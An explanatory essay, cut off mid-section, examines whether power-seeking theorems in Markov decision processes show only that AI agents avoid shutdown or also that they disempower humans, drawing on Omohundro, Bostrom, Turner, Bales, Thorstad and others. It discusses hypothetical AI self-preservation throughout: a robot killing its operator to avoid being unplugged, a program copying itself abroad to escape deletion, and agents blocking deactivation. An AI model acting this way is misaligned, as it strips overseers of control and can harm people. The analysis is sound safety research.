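# Do power-seeking theorems predict that AI agents will disempower others, or only that they will avoid shutdown?

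## What does it mean to say that an agent seeks power?

An agent is any system that chooses its actions for their effect on some goal. In the study of advanced artificial intelligence, an agent seeks power when it takes actions that keep or increase its ability to achieve things. Since about 2008, several researchers have argued that very capable AI agents would tend to seek power almost whatever their goals were, and since the mid-2010s some have proved theorems to that effect in simplified mathematical models.

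People draw two conclusions from this work. The weaker one is that a capable agent will avoid shutdown, and the stronger one is that it will disempower humans. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that killed the person about to switch it off would do both. But an agent can avoid shutdown while taking little power from people. For example, a program whose operators plan to delete it might copy itself to a rented server in another country and continue its work there without bothering anyone. The operators could no longer stop it, but people could otherwise do everything they could before.

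Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes both outcomes for an imaginary robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can protect itself by spreading copies over many places, so that losing any one copy matters less. Or, if it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it can kill the roboticist, since its goal gives it no reason not to. The goal is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on what the robot can do and what it expects other people to do.

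### The vocabulary of decision models

Most of the theorems concern a type of model called a Markov decision process, which can describe, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner in a small flat. The robot is always in one of five *states*: in the hall, kitchen, passage or bedroom, or switched off. In each state it can take certain *actions*, such as rolling into the next room, staying where it is, or pressing its own off button. Fixed rules determine what each action leads to. The kitchen is one move from the hall, and the bedroom is two because the passage lies between. "Off" is a *terminal state*, which the robot can never leave. The process is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

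A *reward function* assigns each state a number representing how desirable that state is under the robot's goal. Suppose the kitchen has a reward of 3, the bedroom 5, and every other state 0. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "from the hall, go to the kitchen and stay". An *optimal policy* collects the most reward possible.

The optimal policy here depends on the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. (Despite the name, a higher rate means a more patient agent.) At a rate of 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away for a quarter. The kitchen is then the better choice, with a total of 3 against 2.5 for the bedroom. At 0.9 the bedroom is better, with 40.5 against 27. The totals are equal at 0.6.

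From the hall, the robot can still reach whichever room its reward function favours, but once it is in "off" it can't go anywhere else. This difference is central to the theorems because they describe optimal policies across a whole range of reward functions. Nothing in the framework makes "off" a bad state. A reward function could give it a reward of 9, and the optimal policy would then be to press the button at once.

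### Goals that serve other goals

The informal argument that AI systems would seek power predates the theorems. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Two of these, self-protection and resource acquisition, bear on shutdown and power. In the transcript of the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) explains that a chess robot that is off or destroyed plays no more chess, so letting that happen is a very poor choice by the standard of its own goal. He also argues that more space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and that an agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

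The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard name and wording. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that there are several things that would, if attained, make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He takes this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit, and asks whether the second follows from the first.

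Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with all sorts of goals do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with most of those goals. Similarly, saying that an agent "seeks" power means that it acts to gain power because power would help it achieve its goals. It need not value power for its own sake, or value anything in the way that people do.

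His account of self-preservation comes with conditions. The agent's goal has to extend some way into the future, and the agent has to be able to do more for that goal by being around. Software complicates this further. An agent that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular machine or running process, and Bostrom suggests that for such agents the continuation of the goal would be a key part of what survival means. The program on the rented server fits this description well. (Omohundro thought that an agent with copies would usually still want to preserve itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.)

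Bostrom's main example of resource acquisition is an agent that faces no serious rivals. Mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, so almost any goal gives an agent some reason to acquire more. Even an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips has such a reason, provided it gives up nothing to get the resources, because it could always use a little more to recheck its count. Bostrom imagines self-reproducing probes spreading through a universe that he assumes is uninhabited, so they would gather resources on a vast scale without taking them from anyone.

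Bostrom brings people into the argument only in his conclusion. He writes that an agent built to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. A footnote adds that human beings might be threats and certainly are physical resources. But harm to others is not among his five convergent values, which are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He derives it by combining those values with the assumption that removing people would let the agent calculate more decimals of pi than cooperating with them would. He also warns that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Omohundro's list of ways to get resources from others likewise leaves open whether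 an agent would harm them, since it includes trade as well as manipulation, theft and murder.

Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that neither of them made much explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers grouped survival, resources, information and the rest under that heading, reasoning that each adds to what an agent can achieve. Survival counts because an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while it exists and none afterwards. The grouping is reasonable enough, but "power" has more than one meaning.

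### Power to and power over

Political theorists have long argued about what power means. One tradition treats it as a relation between people, called *power over*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) illustrates this tradition with Max Weber and Robert Dahl. For Dahl, A has power over B insofar as A can make B act in a way that B otherwise wouldn't. The other tradition treats power as an ability to act or to bring things about, called *power to*. Thomas Hobbes's definition in *Leviathan* fits this second tradition because it describes a man's power as his present means of obtaining some future good, without mentioning other people.

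The choice of words raises the question of whether power is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one party gains another must lose. The political scientist James Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds that assumption in Thucydides, Machiavelli, and modern theorists of international relations such as Robert Gilpin. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, who seems to have introduced the phrases "power to" and "power over", argued instead that the power of a whole society can grow or shrink. Peter Morriss, who treats power purely as an ability, denied that power as such is ever a fixed sum, but accepted that one person can sometimes gain it only if another loses it. Power in those cases can be called *rivalrous power*.

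Hobbes appears on both sides of this debate. He also wrote that one man's power hinders another's, so only the excess of one over the other counts as power. Read sees no inconsistency, because he attributes the conflict to the conditions in which people use their power, namely scarcity and the lack of trust or enforceable law. Under different conditions, the same ability to obtain good things need not come at anyone's expense. An argument that starts from "power to" and concludes that someone loses therefore needs a premise about those conditions.

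Not everyone separates power to from power over so cleanly. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that power to is itself a matter of social relations, which would make the two aspects of a single concept. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes a rivalry between theorists who reduce all social power to power over others and theorists for whom the core notion is the power to effect outcomes. Pansardi's point is easy to see in human societies, since most of what a person can do depends on what other people allow, but it applies much less to a vacuum cleaner alone in a flat. Some theorists hold that control over others is a special case of power to. Even if so, it wouldn't follow that an agent with reason to gain abilities in general has reason to gain that one.

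The best-known theorems are about "power to" rather than "power over". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and builds from this a numerical measure, POWER, which averages over many possible goals. Its examples are money, which helps with most goals, and physical restraint, which hinders most. The opening paragraph mentions that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans as a reason for interest in the subject, but this is not part of the definition. People, however, fear that an agent will control them or leave them unable to do what they could do before.

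### Ways for humanity to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales shows how an argument can confuse "power to" with "power over". Suppose someone reasons that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that AI systems will gain power, so humans will lose it. The first premise is true of illegitimate power over others, since nobody can dominate unless somebody else is dominated, but it is false of "power to". A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do far more than before, while the patients can do more too. Instrumental convergence is primarily a claim about "power to", so the argument uses "power" in two senses and is invalid.

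Bales then distinguishes three things that human disempowerment could mean. *Domination* is being subject to illegitimate power. The power has to be illegitimate because some power over others is harmless or even welcome, like that of a basketball coach who runs the team with the players' consent and for their good. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning in it. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity as a species losing its say in how civilisation develops.

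People can lack influence without being incapacitated. In one of Bales's scenarios, AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it, while humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources. People there could live well and govern themselves, but nearly everything that happens would be beyond their influence. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. An AI system that pays people to work for it is also hard to classify, since it might have a good deal of power over them without making their lives worse.

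The program on the rented server seems to do none of these three things, although domination is a less clear case. Bales draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party can dominate another by being able to interfere at will, even if it never does. If the escaped program were able to control people at will, then on this view it would already dominate them, even if it behaved peacefully. Bales grants that this kind of domination would plausibly follow if AI systems became powerful enough, so he concentrates on whether they would exercise such control. "Disempowering others" usually refers to something an agent does, and in that sense the program has disempowered only the operators who can no longer delete it.

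The stronger conclusion may still be true, and Bales thinks there are better arguments for it than the one from dual nature. An AI system might want control over people to use their labour or to keep them from interfering with it. It might also deprive people of what they need by gathering resources, even if it had no interest in controlling anyone. But each of these arguments relies on further claims about the system's goals and situation, and those claims have to be very strong to support the most radical kinds of disempowerment.

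The claims that an agent will avoid shutdown by whatever means, that it will gather resources, and that it will disempower others each need their own evidence. The program that copies itself supports only the claim about shutdown, and Bostrom's probes in an empty universe support the one about resources without harming anyone. An agent could also disempower people without avoiding shutdown, by taking over their farmland when nobody had tried to switch it off. The chess robot that kills its roboticist avoids shutdown and disempowers someone in a single act, but only because it expected him to keep reaching for the plug and had no easier way to stop him.

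## What do the theorems prove about avoiding shutdown?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that in certain simple environments, most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues first released the paper in 2019 and rewrote much of it before presenting it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Thorstad calls their framework the Orbital Markov Model and notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on it.

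Some of the paper's theorems compare states by their POWER, while others count how many goals make an action optimal. The conclusion about shutdown depends on the theorems that count goals. The paper describes shutdown avoidance as a way of seeking power because of the POWER theorems.

### How POWER measures a state

Take a state s and a discount rate γ. For any one reward function R, there is a largest total reward that an agent could collect starting from s, written V(s, γ). POWER averages this total over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

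POWER(s, γ) = average over R of [ (1 − γ)/γ × ( V(s, γ) − R(s) ) ]

The reward functions come from a probability distribution, which represents the range of goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. The factor (1 − γ)/γ scales down the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent can collect from the next step onwards, on the same scale as the rewards.

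In Turner and colleagues' example, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a terminal state with reward x collects x at every step forever, for a discounted total of x/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first x leaves γx/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the scaling factor gives x. Since x averages 1/2, the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2.

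If the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there forever, the same steps give the larger of the two rewards. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of the current state is 2/3. With n such options it would be n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less than the one before.

An option that doesn't last adds less POWER. If the neighbouring state always sends the agent straight back, the agent can collect that state's reward only every other step. POWER then approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, between the values for one lasting option and two. In simple worlds, an older measure called *empowerment* depends only on how many states the agent can reach within a chosen number of steps. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because it doesn't need an arbitrary horizon.

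POWER assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy for every goal, which can give strange results. For example, a person buying a ticket for next week's lottery counts as having the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. The paper's appendix suggests using the best policy the agent knows about instead, but the main theorems use the original definition.

POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution gave a reward of 1 for being switched off and 0 for everything else, "off" would have the highest POWER of any state. So to say that shutdown usually leaves an agent with less power, Turner and colleagues needed either to defend one distribution or to find a comparison that works for all distributions.

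### Counting goals by moving rewards around

The theorems cover every way of assigning a given set of rewards to states. Suppose a robot vacuum in the hall chooses once between going to the kitchen, going to the bedroom and switching itself off, and then stays in that state for ever. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to those three states.

| Kitchen | Bedroom | Off | Best place to end up |
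|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Kitchen |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Kitchen |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Bedroom |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Bedroom |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Off |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Off |

Shutdown is best in two of the six cases, and staying on is best in the other four. The sizes of the rewards don't affect this count as long as no two are equal, so rewards of 100, 2 and 1 would give the same result.

Turner and colleagues call the full set of reassignments the *orbit* of a reward function, and compare the count to a vote with one ballot for each reassignment. To define this precisely, let f₁ and f₂ be any two quantities that depend on the agent's goal. For example, f₁ could be the probability that staying on is optimal, and f₂ the probability that shutting down is. (For a single known reward function, each probability is just 0 or 1.) Then f₁ ≥most f₂ means that, whatever set of rewards one starts with,

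number of reassignments with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of reassignments with f₁ < f₂

Ties count for neither side. Rewards of 3, 3 and 1 have only three different reassignments. One puts the 1 on "off", which makes staying on strictly better. In the other two, "off" ties with one of the rooms, so staying on wins by one reassignment to none.

So "most" can mean as little as half of the votes that aren't ties. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that the theorem is about most reward functions under symmetry assumptions, not all. The count also gives every reassignment the same weight, although people are more likely to give an AI system some goals than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The vote therefore doesn't measure how likely any particular system is to have a goal that favours staying on.

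The vote becomes an ordinary probability in one special case, when the rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution. Rearranging the rewards then doesn't change their joint distribution, so f₁ ≥most f₂ means f₁ ≥ f₂. If the rewards are also continuous, the robot choosing between two rooms and "off" has a one-in-three chance of having a goal that makes shutdown best.

### The swapping argument

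The proofs pair each vote for shutdown with a different vote for staying on. In the table, "off" is best in the last two rows. Swapping the rewards of "off" and the kitchen turns these into the second row and the first, where the kitchen is best. Repeating the swap undoes it, so two different rows can never turn into the same row. Shutdown therefore can't get more votes than staying on. Staying on wins outright because the two rows where the bedroom is best are left unpaired.

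The general argument compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. It assumes that A *contains a copy* of B, meaning that some way of swapping states in pairs turns every outcome in B into an outcome in A. Write best(A, R) for the highest score that any outcome in A gets under reward function R, and R′ for the reward function after the swap. If B is strictly better than A under R, then

best(B, R′) ≤ best(A, R) < best(B, R) ≤ best(A, R′)

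The middle inequality is the assumption that B is better under R. The right inequality holds because A contains a copy of B's best outcome, and R′ gives that copy the score the original had under R. The left inequality holds because R′ gives each outcome in B the score its copy in A had under R, and none of those scores is higher than A's best under R. So A is strictly better than B under R′, and every vote for B has a partner vote for A.

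The result depends entirely on the layout of the environment, and in particular on whether one set of outcomes fits inside another.

### From larger sets of options to avoiding shutdown

The paper's main result, Theorem 6.13, is about average-optimal policies, for which temporary rewards don't count. A policy's average reward depends on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run, which the paper calls a *recurrent state distribution*. A robot that parks in the kitchen for good spends all its time there, while one that shuttles between the kitchen and the hall spends half its time in each.

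Let D and D′ be two sets of these distributions that the agent can bring about from its starting state. The theorem requires that D contains a copy of D′. It also requires that any other distribution that could be uniquely best for some goal involves none of the states used in D or D′, so that the swap leaves its score unchanged. Under these conditions,

P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average)

where P(D, average) is the probability that something in D gives the highest possible average reward. In other words, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. If D also contains a distribution that is not part of the copy and is uniquely best for some goal, the inequality doesn't hold in the other direction, so the result is more than a general tie.

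Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state x where the agent can stay for ever. If there is at least one other such state that the agent can be certain of reaching, then

P(everything except x, average) ≥most P(x alone, average)

With a third such state, the reverse inequality fails.

For an ordinary state, the corollary proves little. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle at the centre of a room. The corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to stay at that exact spot for ever, but they may well pass through it. A terminal state, by contrast, has no way out, so an agent that ends up somewhere else must have avoided it altogether. When "off" is a terminal state, average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown.

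The tendency gets stronger as the number of options grows. The full flat from the previous section has five lasting states, one of which is "off". If the five rewards are all different, "off" is best in one fifth of the reassignments. With 999 other lasting states, it would be best in one in a thousand, because "off" can swap rewards with each of the 999, and each swap turns the reassignments where "off" is best into a different group where staying on is best.

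In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) writes that the "vast majority" of objective functions would give higher scores to plans that avoid shutdown. That fits an environment with many lasting states, but the 2021 theorem alone guarantees only that at least half would. Later results in the dissertation show that the proportion grows with the amount of power at stake.

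The corollary doesn't specify how the agent avoids shutdown or distinguish harmless means from harmful ones. In the flat, the robot only has to avoid pressing its own off button. If the model also included an owner who came to press the button whenever the kitchen door was open, the robot would have to shut the door or keep out of reach. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible".

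### Agents that care less about the distant future

Theorem 6.13 covers only the limiting case γ = 1, while Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate under stricter conditions. Proposition 6.9 is based on how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot goes from the hall to the kitchen and stays there. The hall's count is 1, and the kitchen's is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total. The robot's total reward is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward.

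Consider two actions, a and a′, that are available in state s. Let F(a) be the set of all visit records that the agent can produce if it takes a whenever it is in s, and F(a′) the same for a′. If F(a) contains a copy of F(a′), then for every γ from 0 to 1:

- POWER after a ≥most POWER after a′, provided that the agent can't get back to s after taking a′
- P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal), provided that no other kind of action in s leads to any of the states that lie beyond a and a′

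For example, suppose the robot in the hall can only press the off button or roll into the kitchen, where it can stand still or carry on to other rooms. Standing still in the kitchen is equivalent in timing to being off, since both begin after one step and last forever. If a goal makes pressing the button strictly better, swapping the rewards of "off" and the kitchen gives a goal that makes rolling into the kitchen strictly better. So at every discount rate, most goals favour the kitchen.

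This wouldn't work if the kitchen were two steps away, because the robot would take longer to reach it than to reach "off". The part about optimal actions also doesn't apply to the full flat, because several actions in the hall lead to the same rooms. Turner and colleagues call the proposition's conditions "hard-to-satisfy". Corollary 6.14 does apply to the full flat, but only for γ = 1. Turner and colleagues also prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

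### When seeking more POWER is a detour

It is not true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. Turner illustrated this in a 2019 post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, with a story he credits to his co-author Rohin Shah. A person can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterward. Trade school therefore keeps three careers open, while college keeps only two.

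With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, three lasting options give a POWER of 3/4 and two give 2/3, so going to trade school seeks more POWER. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two thirds of goals favour a career that requires college, and for those goals trade school would only cause a delay. Turner and colleagues' Proposition B.1 gives an example with the same numbers, in which the action leading to more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3. The two measures can disagree because POWER reflects how well an agent could do on average, while the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best choice.

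In the 2019 post, Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of proving that agents always head for the most powerful states. A powerful state may be too far out of the way. Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out that he was reading too much into an earlier version of the theorem, so he softened his claims.

The published paper therefore connects POWER with optimal behaviour only under certain conditions. One such case is a choice between two actions that lead to non-overlapping sets of long-run outcomes, where one set contains a copy of the other. When γ = 1, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to give the agent more POWER. The choice between dying now and staying alive is often like this, because a dead agent can't reach any of the outcomes it could have reached alive.

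### Which environments do the theorems cover?

These results all apply to agents that follow an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states and always know exactly which state they are in. Turner and colleagues point out that agents can't observe everything in many real tasks, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They explicitly say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the approach to agents that are not optimal.

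Tarsney objects that the theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces. Another critic made this objection in more detail in long exchanges with Turner on internet forums. He argued that the theorems covered fewer environments than the paper suggested, and that readers had to work through about twenty definitions to find out which ones. Turner agreed that the theorems' conditions needed a clearer explanation, but thought that most of the environments people had in mind would meet them.

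One of the critic's examples was a car on a one-way street with four places where it can park for good. The last is a scrapyard, which counts as shutdown. With uniform random rewards and γ = 1, the POWER of the four places is 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. A car at the first place keeps the most POWER by staying there, but staying is optimal for only a quarter of goals. Driving on is optimal for the other three quarters, although it reduces the car's POWER.

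Turner replied that the theorems correctly predict where the car will end up, since the scrapyard is best for only a quarter of goals. They don't predict that it will stay at the first place, because a car that stays for now can still drive on later, so staying and driving on don't form a proper fork. The example therefore shows that "optimal policies tend to seek power" isn't true of every choice an agent makes, but it isn't a counterexample to the result about shutdown.

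The critic also objected that the theorems often fail to apply when the agent can undo its actions. This is a problem for claims about individual moves. If an agent can step back and forth between two states, the POWER of those states can differ by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards, so for a patient agent they have almost the same POWER. But Corollary 6.14 still applies in such environments. For example, the robot can move freely around its flat, and "off" is still only one of its five lasting options.

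Loops can also prevent the corollary from applying. Suppose the vacuum has to keep moving between the hall and the kitchen unless it switches itself off. Its long-run average reward while it is on is then the average for the two rooms. No swap can turn a single state into a pair of states, so the corollary doesn't apply. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0, shutdown is optimal in four of the six reassignments, even though the vacuum can visit more states by staying on. If "off" has the 10, the rooms average only 4.5, and if it has the 9, they average 5. Staying on is better only when "off" has the 0.

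The corollary can also fail to apply when the environment is random, because it requires a second lasting state that the agent can be certain of reaching. The critic pointed out that no such state exists in a version of the video game Pac-Man where a ghost moves at random. The published paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the theorem's conditions hard to meet.

But the theorems give sufficient conditions for a tendency to avoid shutdown, not necessary ones, so the tendency may survive even when the proof doesn't apply. Suppose the vacuum's battery has a 1% chance of dying for good at every step. The vacuum will end up off whatever it does, so every policy has the same long-run average reward, and the corollary doesn't imply that it will tend to avoid the button. If the kitchen next door has a higher reward than "off", however, going there and staying until the battery dies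 is better, at any discount rate above 0 and below 1, than pressing the button.

Turner and the critic also disagreed about what counts as a single state. The critic suggested that one could just as well describe an outcome such as shutdown as a million different states, which would make it the larger set. Turner replied that people can't choose whichever description suits their argument, because the states depend on how designers encode an agent's observations and actions and on how the world works. Another commenter thought that this only moved the choice to the designers. Turner agreed that different designs could give different models, but he considered which designs people will build to be a factual question.

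The result can depend on how the states are described. Suppose the model of the flat has separate states for being off in the hall, the kitchen, the passage and the bedroom. Then the robot is off in four of the eight lasting states. The corollary still holds for each off state separately, since each is best for only one eighth of goals if all the rewards are different. But being off somewhere is now optimal for half of all goals.

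Turner and the critic had a similar argument about a robot in a room with a vase. The critic observed that for every goal that favours keeping the vase intact, a mirror-image goal favours breaking it. Turner answered that he had meant only that most agents wouldn't break the vase immediately, because they could always do it later, and suggested that both points were correct. Similarly, only one eighth of goals in the redescribed flat would have the robot switch itself off in the hall where it starts, although half would have it switch off eventually.

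The critic's most extreme case was an environment whose state includes a complete log of everything the agent has tried to do. If the log keeps recording after shutdown, no state is terminal and every state leads to equally many futures, so POWER is the same everywhere when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner accepted this, and agreed that most goals defined over such logs wouldn't favour staying on. But he argued that the goals people might give an agent are rarely about the contents of a log, and that a real log would stop recording the agent's choices once the agent was destroyed.

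## Do the same proofs say anything about disempowering people?

The theorems about shutdown compare the futures open to a single agent. People can affect those futures, for example by pressing an off button, but the theorems' models contain no measure of what those people want or can do. A proof can therefore show that an agent would stay out of people's reach without showing what happens to them.

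### Ghosts as part of the maze

A Markov decision process has only one decision-maker. Everyone else is part of the fixed rules that determine what each action leads to. Turner and colleagues apply their results to Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze while ghosts chase it. They keep the game's rules of movement but drop its scoring, so the player could have any goal. In the position they describe, a player that goes left dies and enters a permanent "game over" state. The other directions give access to thousands of lasting outcomes, so Corollary 6.14 implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

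In this model, the ghosts are part of the environment, like the walls. They have no reward function and no POWER, so the corollary doesn't measure whether they end up better or worse off. In the commercial game, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for a few seconds after swallowing a special pellet. Eating a ghost and slipping round a corner can both avoid "game over", and the corollary gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

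The robot vacuum is another example. Suppose it can reach the same rooms in two flats, but the owner walks about freely in one and is stuck behind a jammed bathroom door in the other. With independent random rewards, the robot's POWER is the same in both flats, although one owner can do far less than the other.

A model of disempowerment therefore needs a second measure, for the person's power. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines this as what the person can still guarantee for each thing they might want, whatever the AI system does. He rejects POWER because it averages over many possible goals, while the person has only one set of wishes. It also reflects how good the available outcomes are, which is different from how much the person can change them.

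The AI system in Oberman's model can only give advice. A person follows the advice in a fraction ε of their decisions and otherwise does what they would have done without it. Suppose ε is 0.3 and a driver wants to turn right at a junction. If the advice is as unhelpful as possible, the driver can turn right with a probability of at most 0.7. Following advice also makes people rely on it more later. For example, a driver might stop checking the directions because they are usually correct, and after a year be unable to find the way alone.

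A system rewarded for approval in every round can gain from building up this reliance. In one of Oberman's examples, the best policy builds it up in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. Nobody in the model tries to switch the system off, so shutdown avoidance does not explain the person's loss of power.

### The conjecture in the 2021 paper

Turner and colleagues connect their results to other agents only in the discussion at the end. They conjecture that very patient agents, with γ close to 1, would usually gain power by gathering resources at the expense of every other agent around them. They describe this as an extrapolation and don't prove it. They add that they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

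These statements are compatible, since one is about what they expect and the other about what they have shown. They also mention earlier experiments with games for an AI agent and a human player. An agent that minimised the human's empowerment (the older measure based on reachable states) behaved like an adversary, and agents that maximised it were helpful. But the experimenters had made lowering or raising the human's empowerment the agent's objective, so it remains open whether an agent that seeks POWER for itself would reduce other people's power in the process.

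The conjecture depends on at least two assumptions that the theorems don't prove. More resources would have to give the agent a wider choice of lasting outcomes, and the agent would have to get those resources at somebody else's expense.

### How much power would an agent pursue?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems. Thorstad's 2026 paper on instrumental convergence focuses on three of these challenges and sets them against the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk. Carlsmith argues that people will be able and motivated to build powerful AI agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He also argues that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.

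Thorstad thinks this argument needs more than Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things like power. It needs what he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, which adds that they would pursue these things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, money helps with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

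Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar observation about countries. A state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They are sympathetic to the point that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, but they add that exactly how strong convergence arguments are is still under investigation.

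Thorstad calls his first objection to the theorems *premise shifting*. Someone who already believes that an AI system would try to disempower humanity has to explain why people wouldn't switch it off, and a theorem about shutdown avoidance helps with that later step of the argument. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the system would make the attempt, so it leaves Catastrophic Goal Pursuit unsupported.

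Thorstad considers two arguments that could lead from the theorems to disempowerment. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can and stop people from closing those options off. He replies that an agent could value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems are about power. But POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent might want to be well placed to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

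The objection is right that a theorem about shutdown isn't a theorem about seeking control, but it understates the theorem's scope. Thorstad's version of the shutdown claim covers only agents whose goals would lead to catastrophe anyway, whereas Corollary 6.14 covers most goals, including many that would otherwise harm nobody. An agent with a harmless goal might still disempower people to avoid being shut down. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown. Whether they would depends on what other means they have of preventing it.

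### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that designers could remove the threat by changing the environment. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave. The states stand for harmless internal activities such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' reasoning, going there is optimal for most goals. Suppose twenty dream states replace "off" in the example of the robot's four-room flat. If the rewards are independent random draws and γ is 1, the best state is in Dreamland for 20 out of every 24 goals.

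Thorstad sees two ways to defend the theorems. Defenders can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same and wouldn't care how many there were. Thorstad finds the second response more plausible, but accepting it means giving up the way of counting that produced the shutdown result.

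Dreamland is a harder case for the theorems than the flat with four separate "off" states. Turner replied to the flat example that people can't choose whichever description they like, but that reply doesn't apply to Dreamland, because designers could really build one. However, Dreamland would have to run on a computer, and Thorstad's model leaves out the possibility that someone unplugs it. If the model included that possibility, a dreaming agent whose goal favoured one particular dream would have some reason to protect the computer.

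The example shows that counting outcomes does not inherently favour harm. If someone added twenty states in which the agent runs a power station for its owners, most goals would then favour working for people. Thorstad also objects to counting reassigned goals at all, based on how real agents acquire their goals.

### Would removing people keep options open?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that even survival is a convergent goal in general. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a value to every way the world could turn out. He draws these values independently at random, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average.

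Suppose Sia makes a single choice between two acts. For any desires that make the first act better, flipping the value she gives each outcome to the other side of the average produces equally likely desires that make the second act better. So each act has a 50% chance of being the better one, even if one means living and the other dying. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being best, provided Sia can care about the choice itself as well as its consequences.

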